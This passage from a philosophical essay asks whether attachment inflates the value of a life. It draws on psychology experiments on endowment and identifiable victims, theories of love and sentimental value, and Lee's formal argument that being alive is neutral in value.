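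Yechiam and his co-authors acknowledge that the sellers' prices could be close to the right number because two errors cancel out. Many people dislike risk and will pay less than the expected value for any gamble. If this pushes everyone's prices down, ownership could push the sellers' prices back up. So the researchers also checked how well people ranked the lotteries from best to worst, since raising or lowering every price by the same amount doesn't change the order. The sellers did better on this too. Yechiam had proposed in earlier work that the prospect of a loss makes people concentrate more on a task, which would explain why sellers price more accurately.

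The result undermines the inference from "owners value it more" to "owners value it too much", but it doesn't show that attached people are generally better judges. Expected value is a good standard for someone who plays many lotteries and cares only about money, but a person with one ticket and an overdue electricity bill may have sensible reasons to price it lower. People also don't love lottery tickets, so the result may not extend to emotional attachment. A father has paid more attention to his son than the neighbours have, and some of what he sees in the boy may be real, though he may also overlook faults that they notice.

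### Beliefs as possessions, and trades people refuse

People talk about beliefs as if they were possessions. They speak of holding, acquiring, inheriting, clinging to and giving up beliefs, and they say they don't buy an argument. The psychologist Robert Abelson argued in 1986 that people also treat beliefs like possessions, showing them to friends who are likely to admire them, keeping them away from critics, and taking an attack on them personally, as they might if a guest made fun of their furniture.

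Abelson's proposal was an analogy, not an experimental result like those with mugs. It suggests that people would demand more evidence to give up an opinion than they needed to adopt it, which would be a counterpart to the endowment effect. If they do, their mistakes are easier to identify than with mugs, because beliefs can be false. If a woman still believes that her late father ran an honest business after she has seen the second set of account books, her attachment to him, or to the idea of him, has misled her about a fact. But some resistance is reasonable. Someone who has held an opinion for years may have good grounds for it that she can no longer list, and if she gave up her opinions whenever she met an objection she couldn't immediately answer, she would keep few true ones.

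People closely guard the idea that nobody should weigh a child's life against money. Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied reactions to "taboo trade-offs", which set something people regard as sacred against something ordinary, usually money. In an experiment they published in 2000, participants read about Robert, a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars either on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy who would otherwise die, or on the hospital's other needs, such as equipment and salaries. The researchers varied what Robert decided, and whether he found the decision easy or thought about it for a long time.

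Participants thought badly of Robert if he chose the hospital's other needs over Johnny. They also thought worse of him for saving Johnny after long deliberation than for saving him straight away. Other participants read a version in which Robert could save only one of two sick children, and they thought better of him if he deliberated for a long time. So people objected to his treating a child and a sum of money as comparable, not to careful thought about who should live.

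There is a good case that this is an attachment to an idea, which people protect at the expense of actual patients. A hospital has limited money, and a million dollars spent on better equipment and doctors would presumably save some lives too. The choice between Johnny and the budget is then a choice between Johnny and other patients, who are unnamed in the story. If people admire an administrator for agonising over two children but despise him for agonising over a child and a budget, their verdict depends on how the choice is described. An administrator who always chose the child over the budget would soon have no money left to treat other children.

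But Robert's hesitation is evidence about his character. Suppose a friend turned down a large bribe to betray you, but only after thinking it over for a weekend. You would be glad he refused, but you would probably trust him less. Administrators have budgets and careers to protect, and the public cannot check their calculations, so it may be safer to have officials who find some trades unthinkable. Refusing to consider those trades would then be a sound rule even if each life had a finite value that an honest official could calculate.

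This kind of defence supports the rule but doesn't show that participants are right about what Johnny is worth. A philosopher who thinks that no sum of money is equivalent to a person would defend them more directly, by saying they are right. Either way, the experiment is weak evidence that participants overvalue Johnny, because refusing to put a price on a child is different from putting too high a price on him. To find out how much someone is willing to give up for a child, we would have to look at how she uses a limited budget.

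### One hungry child or several million

Donations seem to offer a more direct measure. In 1987 a toddler known as "Baby Jessica" fell into a well in Texas, and the public sent more than $700,000. Appeals for thousands of children in less dramatic danger often raise much less. Psychologists use the term "identifiable victim effect" for the tendency to give more to a specific person than to anonymous or statistical victims.

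In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania five one-dollar bills each to complete a survey about technology, then gave each of them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters contained a picture and a short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others gave statistics on food shortages affecting millions of people in several African countries. People who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, and people who read the statistics gave $1.17.

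Half of the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. The lesson lowered donations to Rokia, to $1.36, but hardly raised donations for the millions described by the statistics, which were $1.26. In another experiment, 159 people gave $2.38 to Rokia alone, $1.14 in response to the statistics alone, and $1.43 when the letter presented Rokia together with the statistics. In a third, people who had just done some arithmetic gave less to Rokia than people who had just written down their feelings about words such as "baby", but the choice of exercise made no difference to donations for statistical victims.

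Small and her co-authors say there is no "correct" value of a life, and that the bias lies only in treating lives inconsistently. They therefore reject the reading that sympathy inflated the value of one girl's life and reflection corrected it. People could remove the inconsistency by giving Rokia less or by giving the others more. The lesson happened to make them give Rokia less, but it was a paragraph about psychology, with no information about her or about what food costs in Mali, so it is unlikely to have revealed that helping her was worth $1.36. Epictetus's comparison of the grieving father with his calm neighbour also leaves open whether the father should grieve less or the neighbour more.

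Later researchers have cast doubt on the effect. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 studies and found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, so identification explained about a quarter of one percent of the variation. The effect was reliable mainly for a single victim or in particular circumstances, such as an appeal with a photograph of a child in poverty who bore little responsibility for needing help. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, tried to replicate the Rokia experiment and found no effect of identification. They also reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data, found signs that journals had favoured positive results, and arrived at a corrected correlation of 0.002. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, describes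 a review by René Bekkers and colleagues in Amsterdam, who report that the effect also failed in field experiments.

Like Kubala's football fan Rafael, donors can feel more strongly about something without valuing it more highly. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* describes several experiments in which only some people saw a picture or description of a particular child. In the experiments that measured emotion, identifying the child made people feel more. It did not make them willing to give more, and in one case a personal letter about a child did worse than a plain account of a hospital's work.

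Donations may be a poor measure of what people think a life is worth. In a meta-analysis, Hornsey, Spence and Chapman found that people who consider a charity effective tend to give more to it, with a correlation of 0.42. But when researchers changed how effective the charity appeared to be, the correlation with giving was only 0.03. Presumably most of those donors still believed that saving ten people is better than saving one. They may give out of habit, or because someone asked.

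Even if the original figures had held up, they would have reflected sympathy for a stranger rather than the tie between a parent and a child, since the people in Pennsylvania had known of Rokia for only about a minute. Experimenters cannot assign children to parents at random, as they can with mugs, so they have no comparison group of otherwise similar parents who have not become attached. For the attachments that matter most to the inflation claim, we have to argue from weaker and more distant cases.

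### When somebody else is attached

Further experiments looked at how people treat the attachments of others. In *It's personal*, Millar, Starmans and colleagues (2016) gave 391 Americans short stories in which someone could save five objects by destroying a sixth. In one story, spilled paint was running towards five posters in an art class. Some participants read that a person could stop the paint by laying a sixth poster in its path, which uses the poster as a means. Others read that the person could block the paint, which would then run towards a sixth poster and ruin it as a side effect. Each poster belonged to a different person, and the posters were personally important to their owners in some versions but not in others. Participants rated how acceptable it would be to destroy the sixth poster.

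When the owners did not care about the posters, participants found it equally acceptable to use the sixth poster as a means or to ruin it as a side effect. When the owners did care, participants found it less acceptable to use the sixth poster as a means, but no less acceptable to ruin it as a side effect. The researchers then gave 788 people a similar story about mugs and also varied the mugs' price. Personal importance had the same effect as before, while price had none.

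The participants seem to have thought that an owner's attachment protects his poster from other people who want to use it, however useful it would be. If they had thought attachment simply raised a poster's value, they should have found the case for the sacrifice at least as strong as before, because all six owners cared about their posters. If caring makes each poster ten times as valuable, destroying one loses ten times as much value, but saving five also gains ten times as much. Millar and his co-authors suggest that people see cherished possessions as extensions of their owners, so that using one up feels like harming the person. This would fit an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which participants thought it perfectly acceptable for someone to sacrifice his own unique property to save other things.

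The researchers caution that when asked whether the action was "acceptable", some participants may have been thinking about the law or good manners. Participants may also have assumed that a cherished poster was irreplaceable and responded to that, although they were willing to let owners sacrifice their own unique property, which counts against this explanation.

The participants were calm onlookers with no attachment to the posters or mugs, like the neighbour whose judgment Epictetus trusted, yet they still gave weight to what the owners felt. So a critic who consults detached people to correct the judgments of attached ones cannot assume that they will ignore attachment. The onlookers may have been right, if being attached to something gives a person a claim that others ought to respect. Or they may have been indulging six people who overvalued their posters. Their ratings measure how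 much attachment changes people's judgments, so they cannot settle how much it should.

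## Can attachment itself make an object or a person worth more?

The onlookers who protected other people's cherished posters may have been right to do so, because caring about a thing might change its worth. The inflation claim assumes that a life already has a certain worth when people become attached to it, and that they then overestimate it. A high valuation could be correct if attachment makes its object worth more or helps people see worth that strangers miss.

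### The Little Prince's rose

Raz (2001), in *Value, Respect, and Attachment*, develops this reply from a scene in Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*. On his tiny planet, the prince looked after a rose that he believed was the only one in the universe. On Earth he finds a garden full of roses that look just like her, and he lies down and cries. Epictetus would have welcomed the discovery, since he wanted people to see whatever they love as one example of a common kind. Raz agrees that growing up involves learning that the people we love are not special just because they are ours, but this doesn't help the prince, who still loves one particular rose.

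A fox explains to the prince what it means to "tame" something. All men look alike to the fox, but if the prince tames him, he will know the prince's step from every other, and the golden wheat will remind him of the prince's hair. The prince goes back to the garden and tells the roses that nobody could die for them. He says his own rose is more important because he has watered her, sheltered her, killed her caterpillars and listened to her grumbling. Another rose might look exactly like her, but it would not have this history with him.

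The fox seems to think that taming anything gives it value, and Raz thinks this goes too far. People form attachments because they believe the object is worth it, and they can be wrong. A man in love has not picked the woman by weighing reasons, but he believes she is a suitable person to love. If he stopped believing this, he would think of his love as an obsession. Raz concludes that an attachment generally has value only if its object is suitable. The standard need not be high, since a person may be a suitable object of love simply by being able to love in return.

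According to Raz, attachment supplies personal meaning. Trying to comfort a suicidal man by reminding him of the great paintings in museums and the many happy lovers in the world would probably make him feel worse. He may not doubt that these things are valuable, but they have no part in his life. Likewise, a woman can admire her city's public life for years, but its fortunes affect how well her own life goes only once she cares and gets involved. Raz says that attachments "appropriate" impersonal value, meaning that they give value that already existed a role in somebody's life.

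If this is right, the premise that attachment does not track worth is too strong. People attach themselves to things they believe to be worthy, so their attachments track worth about as reliably as those beliefs do. A woman who gives her savings and her twenties to a fraudulent guru has an attachment without value, but her mistake does not show that her sister is wrong to love her own children. Still, Raz's account does not answer a critic who thinks that lives have little impersonal value. Raz holds that personal meaning depends on impersonal value, so the critic can accept everything he says about roses and deny that lives are suitable objects of attachment.

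### Keepsakes

The snapshot of the grandmother on the beach has sentimental value. The Blog of the APA's *On Sentimental Value* (2025) gives a similar example, a grandmother's necklace that would have no sentimental value if its owner had found it in a shop. Anthony Hatzimoysis, one of the few philosophers to write about the subject, observed that people treasure useless things such as broken combs and sea pebbles. He concluded that these things are valuable for their own sake. But he was reluctant to call this value "final", because a pebble is neither the ultimate aim of anything people do nor a basic ingredient of a good life, and he suggested "complete value" instead. Fletcher (2008), in *On Hatzimoysis on Sentimental Value*, replies that "final" only means "not instrumental", so a pebble can have final value without being the point of anyone's life.

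Fletcher (2009), in *Sentimental Value*, defines a thing as having sentimental value if and only if it is valuable for its own sake because of certain connections, such as having belonged to a relative, friend, lover or pet, or having been acquired during a significant experience. Fletcher admits that the definition does not explain why some connections create value and others do not. For example, a man who becomes attached to a book merely because his friend once read it seems to have made a mistake if the friend was indifferent to the book and they never discussed it.

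Fletcher argues that keepsakes are valuable for more than the pleasant memories they produce. The owner of a treasured sweater would refuse to swap it for something slightly better at producing pleasure. She would probably give it up for a large enough benefit, but she could reasonably regret it afterwards. If the sweater had only been a source of pleasure, she would have more of the same thing and nothing to regret. Some keepsakes even make people sadder. A widower may know that he would be less unhappy without his wife's letters and keep them anyway.

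Refusing to swap is weak evidence of value, since students refused to swap mugs they had owned for a few minutes. Fletcher's argument requires the refusal and the regret to be reasonable, which a critic will dispute. The widower's letters are harder to dismiss, because a hatred of losing things could explain why he keeps them in a drawer but not why he takes them out and reads them.

Fletcher also describes mistakes that sentimental people make, and these match the two forms of the inflation claim that would be real criticisms. A woman who ruins herself to stay in a house full of memories values the house more than it merits. A parent who thinks his child's painting is good art, when it is only dear to him, mistakes a personal value for an impersonal one. If attachment to the house or the painting were always an error, there would be no proper amount to exceed, and neither mistake would make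 sense.

### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011), a socialist philosopher at All Souls College, Oxford, defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable. He thought that a thing's existing value gives us a reason not to replace it. According to the *Editor's Preface* to a collection of his essays, he began to work out this view when somebody proposed that the college accept outside funding.

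Cohen distinguished two ways of valuing a thing for more than the amount of value in it. He had carried the same eraser throughout his career and would have hated to lose it, even in exchange for one equally worn and dingy. This is personal valuing, which depends on the eraser's relation to him. But he thought people can also value a painting or a college as the particular valuable thing it is, without any special connection to it. He pointed out that a collector can say she will value a picture until something better comes along, but if she says she will *cherish* it until then, she does not cherish it.

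Suppose a town has a chapel worth 100 on some scale of value and could build one worth 105, but only on the same plot. Someone who just wants as much value as possible should demolish the old chapel and gain 5. A conservative in Cohen's sense counts the destruction as a further loss. Cohen gives no figure, so let it be a tenth of the value of whatever the town destroys. The further loss is then 10, which is more than the gain, so the town should keep the old chapel. If the new chapel would be worth 1,000, the gain is 900 and the town should replace the old one. Cohen could accept this. He wrote that a conservative might think it right to replace a building with the greatest one ever and still be distraught about the old one.

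However, if the town rebuilt its chapel forty-eight times, making it 5 percent better each time, the last chapel would be more than ten times as good as the original. The conservative would refuse each step but accept the same total improvement if it came all at once. She can explain this by saying that the gradual route destroys forty-eight good chapels instead of one. But that explanation requires her to care about each new chapel as soon as the builders finish it.

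Cohen did accept something like this. Matthes (2013), in *Engaging with the Past*, quotes him as saying that there is a reason not to destroy a picture painted five minutes ago to make a better one from its pigment. Matthes finds this controversial and offers an example that casts doubt on it. You pick some wild flowers for someone you love, a child steals them, and you pick another bunch just as beautiful. You seem to have no reason to regret losing the first bunch, even though it existed before you picked its replacement.

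Many people would still want to keep the old chapel, but they may be thinking of its history. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that consequentialists, who judge actions by the value of their results, can count historical significance as a source of final value. If three centuries of weddings and funerals add 10 to the chapel's value, it was already worth 110, and the town's alternative was never better. This explanation does not apply to the five-minute-old picture, which has hardly any history.

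In *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021), O'Brien tests whether destruction is bad in itself by comparing two histories of the world. In one, a valuable thing has always existed and then stops existing. In the other, it begins to exist at that same moment and lasts forever. The thing exists for equally long in both, so anyone who prefers the second history apparently objects to destruction itself. In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) grants that some people may have this preference, but doubts that such an abstract preference could explain a reluctance that Cohen attributed to every sane person.

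Quigley's own explanation is that people become attached to the things they live with and that losing them hurts. People who would exchange anything they had for something slightly better would never be content, so some reluctance is good for them, though a much better replacement can still be worth having. This is easier to believe than Cohen's theory, but it concedes much to critics of attachment. The reason to keep the chapel comes from the townspeople's pain and contentment, and it would be just as strong if they were equally attached to an ugly car park. We have seen that hedonists can recommend caring about knowledge for its own sake without thinking that knowledge merits it, and Quigley's simplest argument recommends attachment in the same way.

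### Would a perfect duplicate do?

The wealthy owners of a dog called Missy once paid $2.3 million for an attempt to clone her. Critics told them to get over their sentimental attachment, but Grau, in *Irreplaceability and Unique Value*, thinks they were not sentimental enough. If they could so easily transfer their love to a new dog with the same coat and stubbornness, perhaps they had loved those traits rather than Missy herself.

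Grau then imagines that a close friend of yours leaves for a planet exactly like Earth, where she will live the same life she would have lived here, just as successfully. You will never hear from her again. An exact duplicate, created just before the switch, takes over her job and her friendships. Your friend is fine, and the duplicate has every quality you liked in her, but most people would feel that they had lost something. They would also be hurt if they were going to be replaced in this way and a friend who knew about it didn't mind.

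The French philosopher Pascal would have called this confused. He noticed that smallpox can destroy a woman's beauty, and with it a man's love for her, without destroying the woman. The same is true of her judgment and memory, so he concluded that we never love a person, only qualities. If he was right, you ought to be content with the duplicate, and your preference for the original inflates her value. Three modern theories of love lead to different answers.

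Harry Frankfurt held that love does not have to be a response to value. His children were precious to him because he loved them, not the other way round. On this view, a duplicate could not replace the child he loves, simply because it is not that child. But nothing about the child makes it correct to love her and incorrect to love the duplicate. Grau reports that when Frankfurt imagined meeting an exact duplicate of his daughter, he was not sure how he would respond. His theory also sets no limit on what a person may love. If somebody loved Crisp's saucer of mud, it would become precious to that person, whereas Raz could say that mud is not a suitable object.

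Niko Kolodny thinks that our reason for loving people is our relationship with them. "She is Jane" is no reason to love Jane, since it only says who she is. Her being the friend who sat with you in hospital is a reason, and it does not apply to the duplicate, who only seems to remember doing it. So you are right to prefer your friend. Jane might object that you then love the relationship rather than her. Matthes helpfully distinguishes the basis for valuing something from the thing valued. A man values his umbrella because it keeps off the rain, but he still values the umbrella itself.

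David Velleman holds that love responds to the value people have simply as persons, which he understands as dignity in Kant's sense, a worth that has no equivalent. Everyone must at least respect this value in everyone else. Love is a further, optional response, in which we drop our emotional defences against a particular person. The duplicate is also a person, worth no less than your friend, but treating her as a substitute would show that you had not appreciated the value of either. But every stranger has this value too, so it cannot explain why a man should save his wife before somebody else's. Velleman accepts this and says the man's reasons to save his own wife first come from such things as their commitments to each other.

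The theories also differ on what would happen if a drug ended a father's love for his son overnight. On Frankfurt's view, the boy would lose the special value he had for his father. Kolodny would say that the father still had the same reasons to love his son but had stopped responding to them. Velleman would say that the boy was worth the same as before. So only Frankfurt thinks that love creates the value. On his theory, a father can hardly love his son too much, because there is no earlier value for his love to exceed. On the other two views, a father's love can be mistaken, but not merely because it is intense or because the neighbours don't share it.

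All three philosophers need to explain what it means to call a person irreplaceable. In *Pessimism and the Tragedy of Strong Attachments*, O'Donnell (2025) counts the belief that the object is irreplaceable as a feature of strong attachment, so if such beliefs are generally false, our strongest attachments involve a mistake. A unique history is not enough to make such a belief true, since every paper clip has one. Matthes proposes that a thing is irreplaceable in a way that matters only if no possible substitute would be valuable in the same way. An umbrella is replaceable by this test, and so are some things that people value for their history. A fan who wants a guitar that Jimi Hendrix played can accept any of the guitars he played. If your father's ring somehow split into two rings with the same past, either would do, and copies of a mind might raise the same problem.

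People can pass the test more easily than guitars. Raz describes parents who lose a child, have another, and are just as happy with the second. They may still think the first was irreplaceable, because being their first child was part of what made that relationship good, and nobody else can be their first child. Matthes discusses Dan Moller's evidence that widowed people recover surprisingly fast and tend to remarry soon. This doesn't necessarily mean that spouses are more replaceable than they like to think, because a widow can be happy in a second marriage without believing that her new husband is valuable to her in the same way as the old one.

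However, being irreplaceable does not make a thing worth more. The last umbrella in the world would be irreplaceable, but it would still only keep off the rain. In 1944 the British writer Harold Nicolson declared that he would save St Mark's in Venice even if it meant the death of his sons, because the irreplaceable matters more than the replaceable. This implies that his sons were replaceable. He also wrongly assumed that whether anything could take a building's place settles how much the building is worth.

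### What do other people owe to an attachment?

If attachment makes an object valuable only to the person attached to it, other people seem to have little reason to preserve it. A critic can accept that the prince's rose is precious to him and still ask why anyone else should water her. This objection is largely right about keepsakes. Fletcher thinks we should not damage other people's sentimental possessions but need not pay to repair them. Quigley adds that losing something we are attached to is painful, and that this pain, like pain in general, gives other people a reason to prevent it. Both reasons concern the owner. If the granddaughter died and nobody else cared about the beach snapshot, her neighbours would have little reason to keep it.

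The critic is also right that a father's love for his son cannot be a stranger's main reason to save the boy. If it were, a lifeguard would have much less reason to rescue an orphan with no friends, and almost everyone rejects that. But a lifeguard who swims out to the orphan thinks the child's life is worth a considerable risk, despite having no tie to him. Attachment to the child cannot have inflated that judgment, although attachment to an idea about saving lives might have.

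Persons also differ from keepsakes in that they usually want to go on living, whoever else loves them. Once we have considered everyone who is fond of a necklace, there is nobody left to consider, because the necklace has no stake in its own survival. A boy's life may have value for him in particular, but that does not mean other people can ignore it. A headache is bad only for the person who has it, and that is reason enough for someone else to fetch an aspirin. The father on the beach cannot expect the lifeguard to love his son, but he does not need that love, because he can point out that the boy is about to lose everything he has.

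## Is being alive good in itself, or only for what a life contains?

The drowning boy is about to lose the friendships, pleasures and discoveries that his later years would have held. Some philosophers count the loss of life itself as a further loss, because they think being alive is good for a person whatever else happens to him. Others think being alive matters only for the good and bad things a life contains. Testing the claim that attachment inflates the value of a life requires an independent estimate of that value, and the estimate depends partly on who is right.

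### Experience itself

The best-known statement of the view that being alive is good in itself comes from Thomas Nagel's *Death* (1970). Nagel writes that some elements of experience make a life better and others make it worse, but that what remains when we set both aside is "not merely neutral: it is emphatically positive". A life can therefore be worth living even when its bad elements outweigh its good ones, because experience itself is good. This passage is missing from the article first published in the journal *Noûs* and appears in a later version. Andrew Lee, in *The Neutrality of Life* (2023), compares the idea to a pair of scales on which the plate for the goods is itself heavy, so the bads must exceed the goods by some margin before the scales balance.

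Nagel values conscious life and thinks that more of it is better than less. He does not think biological survival alone is valuable. He thinks almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and spending twenty years in a coma before dying without waking up.

The coma doesn't help us decide between the two views, since someone who values only a life's contents will also see nothing worth having in those twenty years. To decide, we need a life that is conscious but bad on balance. In *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*, Kriegel imagines God telling you that the rest of your life will be slightly more unpleasant than pleasant. You will have some joy and no torture, but more bad moods than good ones. God offers to spare you this by turning you into a zombie, a creature that behaves exactly as you would but experiences nothing. Kriegel would decline, and thinks it perfectly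 rational to do so. He concludes that experience as such adds value to a life, over and above how pleasant or unpleasant it is.

Many people would probably decline too, but they may have other reasons. A woman who turns God down might be thinking of her daughter's wedding, or of a book she wants to finish. If friendship and knowledge are good in themselves, as many philosophers believe, then a slightly unpleasant future can be good on balance because it contains them. So Kriegel's example is better evidence against hedonism than for Nagel's view. Lee similarly suggests that some of the bad lives people judge worth living may not really be bad. To test Nagel's view properly, we would have to take away the wedding and the book as well, until the years ahead were bad by every standard. It would then be much less obvious that anyone should refuse God's offer.

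### A condition for good things

In *The value of staying alive*, a chapter of the book in which he discusses the Little Prince's rose, Raz (2001) argues that life is a precondition of good and is not good unconditionally. A life's value comes from its activities, relationships and experiences, so the value of staying alive depends on what the coming years would contain, or perhaps on what it is reasonable to expect of them. Similarly, a concert hall must be open for anyone to enjoy a concert there, but there is no reason to be glad it is open if nothing good is on the programme.

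Nagel lists perception, desire, activity and thought as goods so general that they make up human life. Raz could agree that seeing and thinking are usually good, and count them as part of what a life contains.

*Euthanasia and well-being* (Edward, 2022) questions whether Raz applied his view consistently. In a 2012 lecture on euthanasia, Raz considered people who live in great, constant pain. He could not see what mistake one such person makes by choosing to die, or another by choosing to live. Edward takes Raz's solution to be that the choice itself settles the matter: if the first person chooses death, his life is not worth continuing, and if the second chooses to go on, hers is. But Raz had written in *The Morality of Freedom* that people pursue goals because they believe the goals have value independently of being chosen. Edward objects that, if this is so, a life of pain must get its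 worth from some goal that was already valuable, and not from the choice to live.

Raz has a fairly good answer. He held that, apart from biological needs, a goal contributes to a person's well-being only if the person willingly accepts it. Suppose a man in pain wants to see how his grandchildren turn out. That goal is worth having whether or not he adopts it, but it can make his life better only because he has adopted it. Another man in the same pain may have no such goal left. On this interpretation, the first man's choice matters because it commits him to something that was already valuable. One of the goals Raz mentioned was simply to experience the world, which comes rather close to Nagel's view.

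Raz did not leave the value of a life without consciousness to choice. He called a vegetative life an easy case, plainly not worth living because it is barely animate. Edward contrasts this with Raz's support for the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who opposed defining law as one type of something broader that we understand less clearly. "A life not worth living" is a less clear idea than "a vegetative life", so Raz seems to be doing what Hart advised against. This objection is weak, because Raz was not defining anything. A farmer can be sure that a salt flat is bad farmland without defining bad farmland. Raz's verdicts on great pain and permanent unconsciousness are also consistent, because someone in great pain can still pursue goals, unlike someone who will never be conscious again.

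Edward (2022), in *Disordered faculties*, adds that Raz elsewhere dismissed the life of an amoralist, who cares for no friends or family, as severely limited. Supporters of euthanasia could say that a life of constant pain is also severely limited, and therefore not worth living. But a limited life can still be worth living, and most people would think that the friendless amoralist's life often is.

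### Lee's argument that life is neutral

Lee agrees with Raz that the contents are all that count, but argues for it by asking how much value being alive could add. He calls the total value of a life L, for the person who lives it, its global value, and assumes that a life is worth living if the total is above zero. The total has two parts:

global value of L = γ(L) + λ(L)

Here γ(L) is the value of the life's contents, λ(L) is the value of life itself, and τ(L) is the length of the life in years. Anyone who agrees with Nagel thinks λ(L) is positive. Lee considers different ways λ(L) could depend on τ(L) and finds each unacceptable.

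Suppose a man lives for 73 years, roughly the world's life expectancy in 2020, and the contents of his life are worth −1 a year on average, or −73 in total. If a follower of Nagel considers this life only just worth living, being alive must have added slightly more than 73, which we can round to 73.

The simplest suggestion is that twice as much life has twice as much value:

λ(L) = a × τ(L)

The constant a is the value of being alive for a year, which is 1 in the man's case. Suppose someone has an empty life of uniform grey experience, with no pleasure or pain, no desires, no knowledge and no friends. Its contents are worth nothing, but it gains 1 every year. A woman who has 73 wonderful years worth 50 each gets 3,650 from the contents of her life and 73 from being alive. Her total is 3,723, so an empty life of 3,724 years would be better than hers. Lee makes the empty life endless, which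 gives it infinite value. It is then better than any excellent life of finite length, even one lasting almost a quadrillion years, yet few people would choose the empty life.

Perhaps being alive adds the same fixed amount to every life, however long it lasts:

λ(L) = b

In the example b is 73, so an endless empty life is worth only 73 and the woman's life is far better. But a very short life now gets the full amount too. A one-minute life of pure suffering, with contents just short of −73, would be worth living because being alive adds 73. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the man's 73 years lasted 525,600 × 73 = 38,368,800 minutes, and the suffering in the short life is about 38 million times as bad per minute as his. Lee calls this life Swift Hell, and it is hard to believe that it would be worth living. The fixed amount also does little for the man, because if he lived to 74, his contents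 would come to −74 and his life would no longer be worth living.

Lee then considers a compromise in which a longer life always gets more value from being alive, but never more than a certain limit:

λ(L) = c × τ(L) / (τ(L) + n)

The limit is c, and n is the number of years it takes to get half of it. If n is very large, this formula behaves like the first one and the endless empty life becomes extremely valuable. If n is very small, it behaves like the second and short, terrible lives become worth living. Lee sets n at 73 to see whether a middle value avoids both problems. The man then gets half of c, so c is 146. Apart from the slight excess, the results for four lives are:

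| Life | Length | Contents | Life itself | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Life (the man's) | 73 years | −73 | 73 | 0 |
| Good Life (its mirror image) | 73 years | 73 | 73 | 146 |
| Short Hell | 1 year | −1.97 | 1.97 | 0 |
| Empty life | endless | 0 | 146 | 146 |

Once we include the slight excess, the endless empty life is marginally better than Good Life, and Short Hell is worth living although it is nearly twice as bad per year as Bad Life. Lee finds both results implausible. He also describes a life of 100,000 years that is slightly better per year than the man's. If its contents are worth −0.9 a year, they total −90,000, and being alive adds less than 146. This life is therefore not worth living, even though the man's life, which is shorter and worse per year, is worth living.

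### What can a defender of Nagel say?

A defender can reply that the figures in the table are not very shocking. If −1 a year means a mildly unpleasant life, then Good Life is only mildly pleasant, and Short Hell, despite its name, is one rather unpleasant year. The woman with 73 wonderful years still has a total of 3,723, against 146 for the endless grey. With these numbers, no life, however short, can be worth living if its contents average worse than −2 a year, so Swift Hell cannot be worth living. Choosing a smaller n helps further with the empty life. If n is 10, then c is 83, and Good Life beats the endless grey by 146 to 83. But some short lives with contents as bad as −8 a year then become worth living.

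So Lee overstates his case when he says that every value of n has implausible results, at least against people who think a bad life is worth living only if it is mildly bad. His argument is more effective against Nagel, who thought that life could be worth living even when bad elements are plentiful. If −1 a year means serious misery, then +1 a year means great happiness, and with n at 73 the endless grey is as good as a long and very happy life.

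The compromise has a worse problem when people are deciding whether to go on living. Being alive adds nearly 2 in the man's first year but only about 0.5 in his seventy-third, while the contents of his life subtract 1 every year. After about thirty years, each further year takes away more than it adds, so it would have been better for him to die at 30 than at 73. Whatever the value of n, this point comes by the age of 37. Nagel's view was attractive because it seemed to explain why people in bad circumstances are right to hold on to life, but the compromise implies that many older people in those circumstances are wrong to do so.

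It is also unclear why being alive should add less value as the years go by. Kriegel illustrates this with Vulcans, David Chalmers's name for creatures that have experiences like ours except that nothing feels pleasant or unpleasant to them. If their experience is valuable and each year is worth as much as the last, an immortal Vulcan is eventually better off than a person with 900 years of joy. Kriegel would choose the 900 years "in a heartbeat". A formula that limits the total value avoids this result, but boredom can't explain the limit, because Vulcans don't get bored. The formula's defender needs a reason for the limit other than avoiding the result.

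A defender could measure the value of being alive by how many good things a life contains, not by its length. Being alive would then add nothing to the value of the endless grey or Swift Hell, because they contain nothing good, while the man's life might still be worth living if it had many good things alongside the bad. Lee admits that his earlier arguments do not work against this view, but he objects that it no longer makes life itself good. If someone claimed that belief was valuable, but only when it amounted to knowledge, we would conclude that knowledge was the valuable thing. Lee seems right about this, and the defender has in effect moved to Raz's position, on which being alive is good only if the life has good contents.

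A defender could also hold that being alive is good but that the smallest good or bad within a life always outweighs it. This avoids every strange result above, but it abandons the original idea, because a single pinprick would then be enough to cancel the value of being alive. A more technical proposal values a short life roughly by its total and a very long one mainly by its yearly average. Lee grants that this may give the right result for the table's four lives. But it also implies that living some extra good years could make a good life worse, if they brought down the average.

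Nobody has shown that λ(L) must be zero, and most of Lee's arguments don't rule out a small, bounded value for being alive. But once we count knowledge and friendship among a life's contents, we have little reason left to accept such a value.

### Does neutrality make death harmless?

If being alive is neutral, it might seem that people lose nothing by dying. Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, did hold that "death is nothing to us". His argument in the *Letter to Menoeceus* (Epicurus) is very short, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) fills in the missing steps. In a simplified form, it goes like this:

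1. Only experiences are good or bad for a person in themselves.
2. Anything else is bad for her only if it causes her to have bad experiences.
3. Being dead is not an experience, and it does not cause any.
4. So being dead is not bad for her.

Epicurus's argument is about being dead, so it does not show that a painful death is harmless. He thought many people dread being dead for no reason, and that it is foolish to suffer in advance over something that will cause no trouble when it comes.

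Epicurus would have agreed with Lee that length of life has no value of its own. He wrote that the wise choose the most pleasant food rather than the largest portion, and that they choose time in the same way. But someone who prefers pleasant food has a reason to mind when a waiter takes the plate away half full. To deny that death can be bad for the same reason, Epicurus needs the further claim that an event can be bad for someone only if it makes him feel something bad, and that claim is false. An anaesthetic is good for a patient because it prevents pain, even if it causes no pleasure. By the same reasoning, a sedative that makes a man sleep through his sister's wedding is bad for him, even though he feels nothing.

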